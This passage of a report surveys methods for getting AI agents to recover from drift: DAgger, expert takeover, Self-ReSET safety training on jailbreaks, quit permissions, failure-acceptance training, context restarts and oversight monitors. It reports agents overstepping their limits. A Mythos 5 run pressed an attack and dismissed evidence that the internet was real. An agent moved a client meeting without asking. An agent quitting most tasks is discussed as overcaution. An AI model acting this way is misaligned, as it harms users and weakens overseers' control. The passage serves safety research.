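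Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on the game Super Mario Bros. Programs that only copied the expert often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from further back and never showed them how to get free. With DAgger, the program got stuck in the early rounds, was shown what the expert would do there, and learned to get out.

The method also changes how errors grow with the length of a run. With ordinary copying, the extra loss can reach εT². DAgger keeps the error rate ε low on the learner's own states, so the extra loss is at most

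uTε

plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Suppose a run has 500 steps, ε is 1 in 10,000, and no mistake costs more than five steps to put right. The main part of the bound is then 0.25, compared with 25 for ordinary copying. This comparison flatters DAgger somewhat, because the learner's own states are more varied and its error rate there will probably be higher. At 1 in 1,000 the figure would be 2.5, which is still a tenth of the worst case for copying.

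The proof requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT and a policy within the learner's range that does well on all the collected states. It offers little protection against irreversible mistakes, because u can then be as large as T.

### Stronger models as experts

To use DAgger on an office agent, a person would have to read the full context at each of several hundred steps and write down what they would have done. Researchers have therefore used a stronger model as the expert.

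In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 student models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to fix bugs in real software, with a 30-billion-parameter model as the expert. At each turn, either the student or the expert was picked at random to act. The expert acted often at first and less as training went on, because a weak student acting alone early on mostly ends up in hopeless states. Whichever model acted, the student learned from the action the expert would have taken.

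The table shows the share of 466 bugs that the students fixed after each kind of training. In the third row, the student worked alone, with the expert's probabilities as feedback on each token it wrote.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Copying the expert's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Feedback on the student's own runs | 23.4% | 26.2% |
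| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger did better at both sizes, but with 466 bugs, either gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. The evidence that DAgger beats copying is stronger.

Li and colleagues also measured how far the 4-billion-parameter student's choices differed from the expert's in the states the student reached. With copying, the gap shrank at first but grew again as training continued. The gap stayed small with DAgger and ended about 20 per cent lower than with copying. We would expect this if copying alone stops helping once the student leaves the expert's path.

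A simpler method has the expert take over only once per run. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), Lauffer, Deng and colleagues let the student start each task and switched to the expert at a random point in the first 30 turns. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, and the expert then found and fixed it. The student learned only from the expert's turns, and only if the finished code passed its tests. At 7 billion parameters, students trained this way fixed 14 per cent more bugs than students trained to copy whole expert runs, and at 32 billion they fixed 13 per cent more. DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply to this method, because many of the states in the training data come from the expert's actions after the switch.

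Passing the tests was too weak a filter for choosing training runs. When Lauffer and colleagues trained student models on their own successful runs, performance could fall considerably. Some of those runs contained long loops in which the student read file after file, and training reinforced the loops. Training for safety would have a similar problem, because an agent that moves Dana's client meeting without asking can still complete its task of getting everyone to the training session.

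Both experiments measured bug fixing, so they show that agents can learn to recover from a bad position but give little evidence about whether those agents become safer. The expert may also continue in the wrong direction after taking over from a drifted agent, as Qwen3-235B did in the simulated investment fund, and the student would then learn to do the same.

### Learning to recover without an expert

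*Self-ReSET* uses no expert and instead rewards the model for recovering from unsafe reasoning in whatever way it finds. While the model reasons about a request, a second model checks the text token by token. If the reasoning becomes unsafe, the training program cuts it off at the first unsafe token and stores the fragment. The model later continues from that fragment and earns a reward if its final answer is safe. Refusing a harmless request earns nothing, so the model can't succeed by refusing everything. The program discards the oldest fragments as new ones arrive, so that the model practises on mistakes close to those it still makes.

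On one collection of jailbreaks, training with *Self-ReSET* raised Qwen3-8B's share of safe answers from 56 to 95 per cent. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 83 per cent, and a rival method, in which the model practised recovering from unsafe reasoning prepared in advance, reached 80 per cent. For this model, practice at recovery improved on ordinary reinforcement learning only when the mistakes were its own. The prepared mistakes did help the two other models in the comparison, though less than *Self-ReSET* did.

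A harder test gave models reasoning that shifted gradually from harmless to harmful. After training, two models that had never answered safely in this test did so 23.5 and 37 per cent of the time.

All of this concerned single answers in a chat. Rewarding only the final answer works for a chatbot because its unsafe reasoning does no harm if the answer is safe. But an agent may have sent the private notes before it recovers. To train an agent this way, developers would need to score each action as well as the final result, and use simulated tools so that training harms nobody.

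### Permission to quit

An agent can also leave an unsafe state by ending the task. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end its task, but the command didn't work. Anthropic later tested how much a working exit would have changed its internal research model's behaviour. It edited the instructions in the model's record to say that the model could end the task with a certain command if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. The instructions also said that the model had to give a valid reason and would not be penalised.

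When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it found its target gone, it quit within four turns in every rerun. When restarted from the later point where it was considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in 40 per cent of reruns.

Spread evenly over ten turns, 40 per cent is about 5 per cent a turn, the same as the recovery rate in the two-context example. In that example, about 29 per cent of drifted periods ended in failure. At the same failure rate, an agent that always left within four turns would do harm in at most 8 per cent of drifted periods. An exit is therefore much more useful if the agent takes it as soon as something goes wrong.

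The model may have been slower to quit at the later point because of what was in its record by then. It had taken more than 100 actions since losing its target, and in the edited version it had passed up the exit every time. In earlier reruns, a reminder of the task's scope worked much less well once the record included the model ignoring it. The wording may also have mattered, since the offer applied to a broken environment and the model was by then working on a different question. Anthropic could separate these explanations by making the offer for the first time at the later point.

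*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested giving agents the option to quit, across 12 models and 144 simulated tasks. The instructions were well meant but vague, and a careless action could do damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, without saying which Alice Smith. Quitting meant stopping with an explanation, so the user could clarify the request and try again.

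Telling the models that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. A longer prompt, which said they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely, raised it by 0.40. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that models have a "compulsion to act", which permission alone doesn't overcome.

The models responded very differently to the longer prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 quit 72 per cent of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2. GPT-5, already the safest, quit 12 per cent and gained 0.33 points. Llama 3.1 8B never quit and became no safer.

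Average helpfulness fell by only 0.03 points with the longer prompt, but it would probably fall further in ordinary office work, where an agent that gave up on 72 per cent of its tasks would be of little use. The simulated tasks were deliberately hazardous, so an agent that went ahead often failed to help anyway.

### Training agents to accept failure

A model that has learned to finish every task may not stop even when it has a way to. Anthropic's remedy is to train the model on ordinary tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, and to reward it only for accepting failure. Anthropic left this kind of exercise out of Mythos 5's final training.

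Mythos 5 scored an average of 5.2 out of 10 for biased reasoning midway through its training, when Anthropic split off the version with more of these exercises. The released version improved to 4.1 by the end of training, but the other version improved more than twice as much. The exercises may not explain the whole difference, because Anthropic also changed the released version's rewards to penalise unnecessary clarifying questions, which could itself teach a model to continue when it is in doubt.

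Anthropic had left the exercises out because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and because its employees found the version without them much more usable. Its alignment tests at the time showed only a small difference between the two versions, within the usual variation. It now thinks the exercises were not a major cause of the laziness. The benefit was hard to see because those tests didn't recreate the conditions of the incidents, and testing this kind of remedy on short, solvable tasks will mostly show its drawbacks.

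### Starting again with a fresh context

A fresh context removes the agent's record of its own mistakes, precedents and excuses. The best evidence that this can help is that separate instances of Mythos 5 recognised signs that the internet was real, which the model had dismissed during its run. But a restart may achieve little if it corrects the facts and keeps the plan, since Mythos 5 continued its attack when restarted from AISI's corrected summary.

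A restart can also remove what was keeping the agent safe. In the two-context example without recovery, the risk over 500 steps is 36.5 per cent. Suppose the agent gets a new context every 100 steps.

| What happens at each restart | Risk over 500 steps |
|---|---|
| The new context always clears the drift | 24.8% |
| Half of drifted agents stay drifted | 30.5% |
| The drift always clears, but one restart in 20 causes new drift | 36.9% |

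If one summary in 20 drops a restriction that the agent needed, the restarts are no better than leaving the agent alone. Real summaries drop restrictions far more often than that, although many of the dropped restrictions would never have mattered. A developer also can't assume that a new summary will make an agent more careful, since Mythos 5's two compactions had opposite effects.

Developers could avoid much of this loss by copying the user's original instructions word for word into each new context and summarising only the rest. Serval's counting experiment gives this some support, since repeating the correct count before every message corrected the model. Developers would also need to copy any restrictions the user adds later.

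Wang and colleagues compared four kinds of memory for agents that keep notes between tasks. Keeping the raw records and discarding the advice drawn from them after each task gave the highest success rate in eight of nine combinations of model and task type. The discarded advice can still have some influence, because the run it shaped stays in the records.

A new context also leaves the outside world as it was, including any accounts or scripts that an earlier session left behind.

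### When somebody else has to step in

An agent that neither recovers nor quits needs somebody to stop it. OpenAI added oversight that covers the whole trajectory and can pause a run until the user reviews it. In replays of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low-severity.

Stepping in after every error would waste effort, since agents repair about half of their errors unaided. Duan and colleagues therefore built a program that predicts, when an error occurs, whether the agent will repair it. It scored 9 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the best existing method. This prediction is useful when the only harm from waiting is lost time. When the next step is a payment or a deletion, a person has to check it first, even if the agent usually corrects its mistakes.
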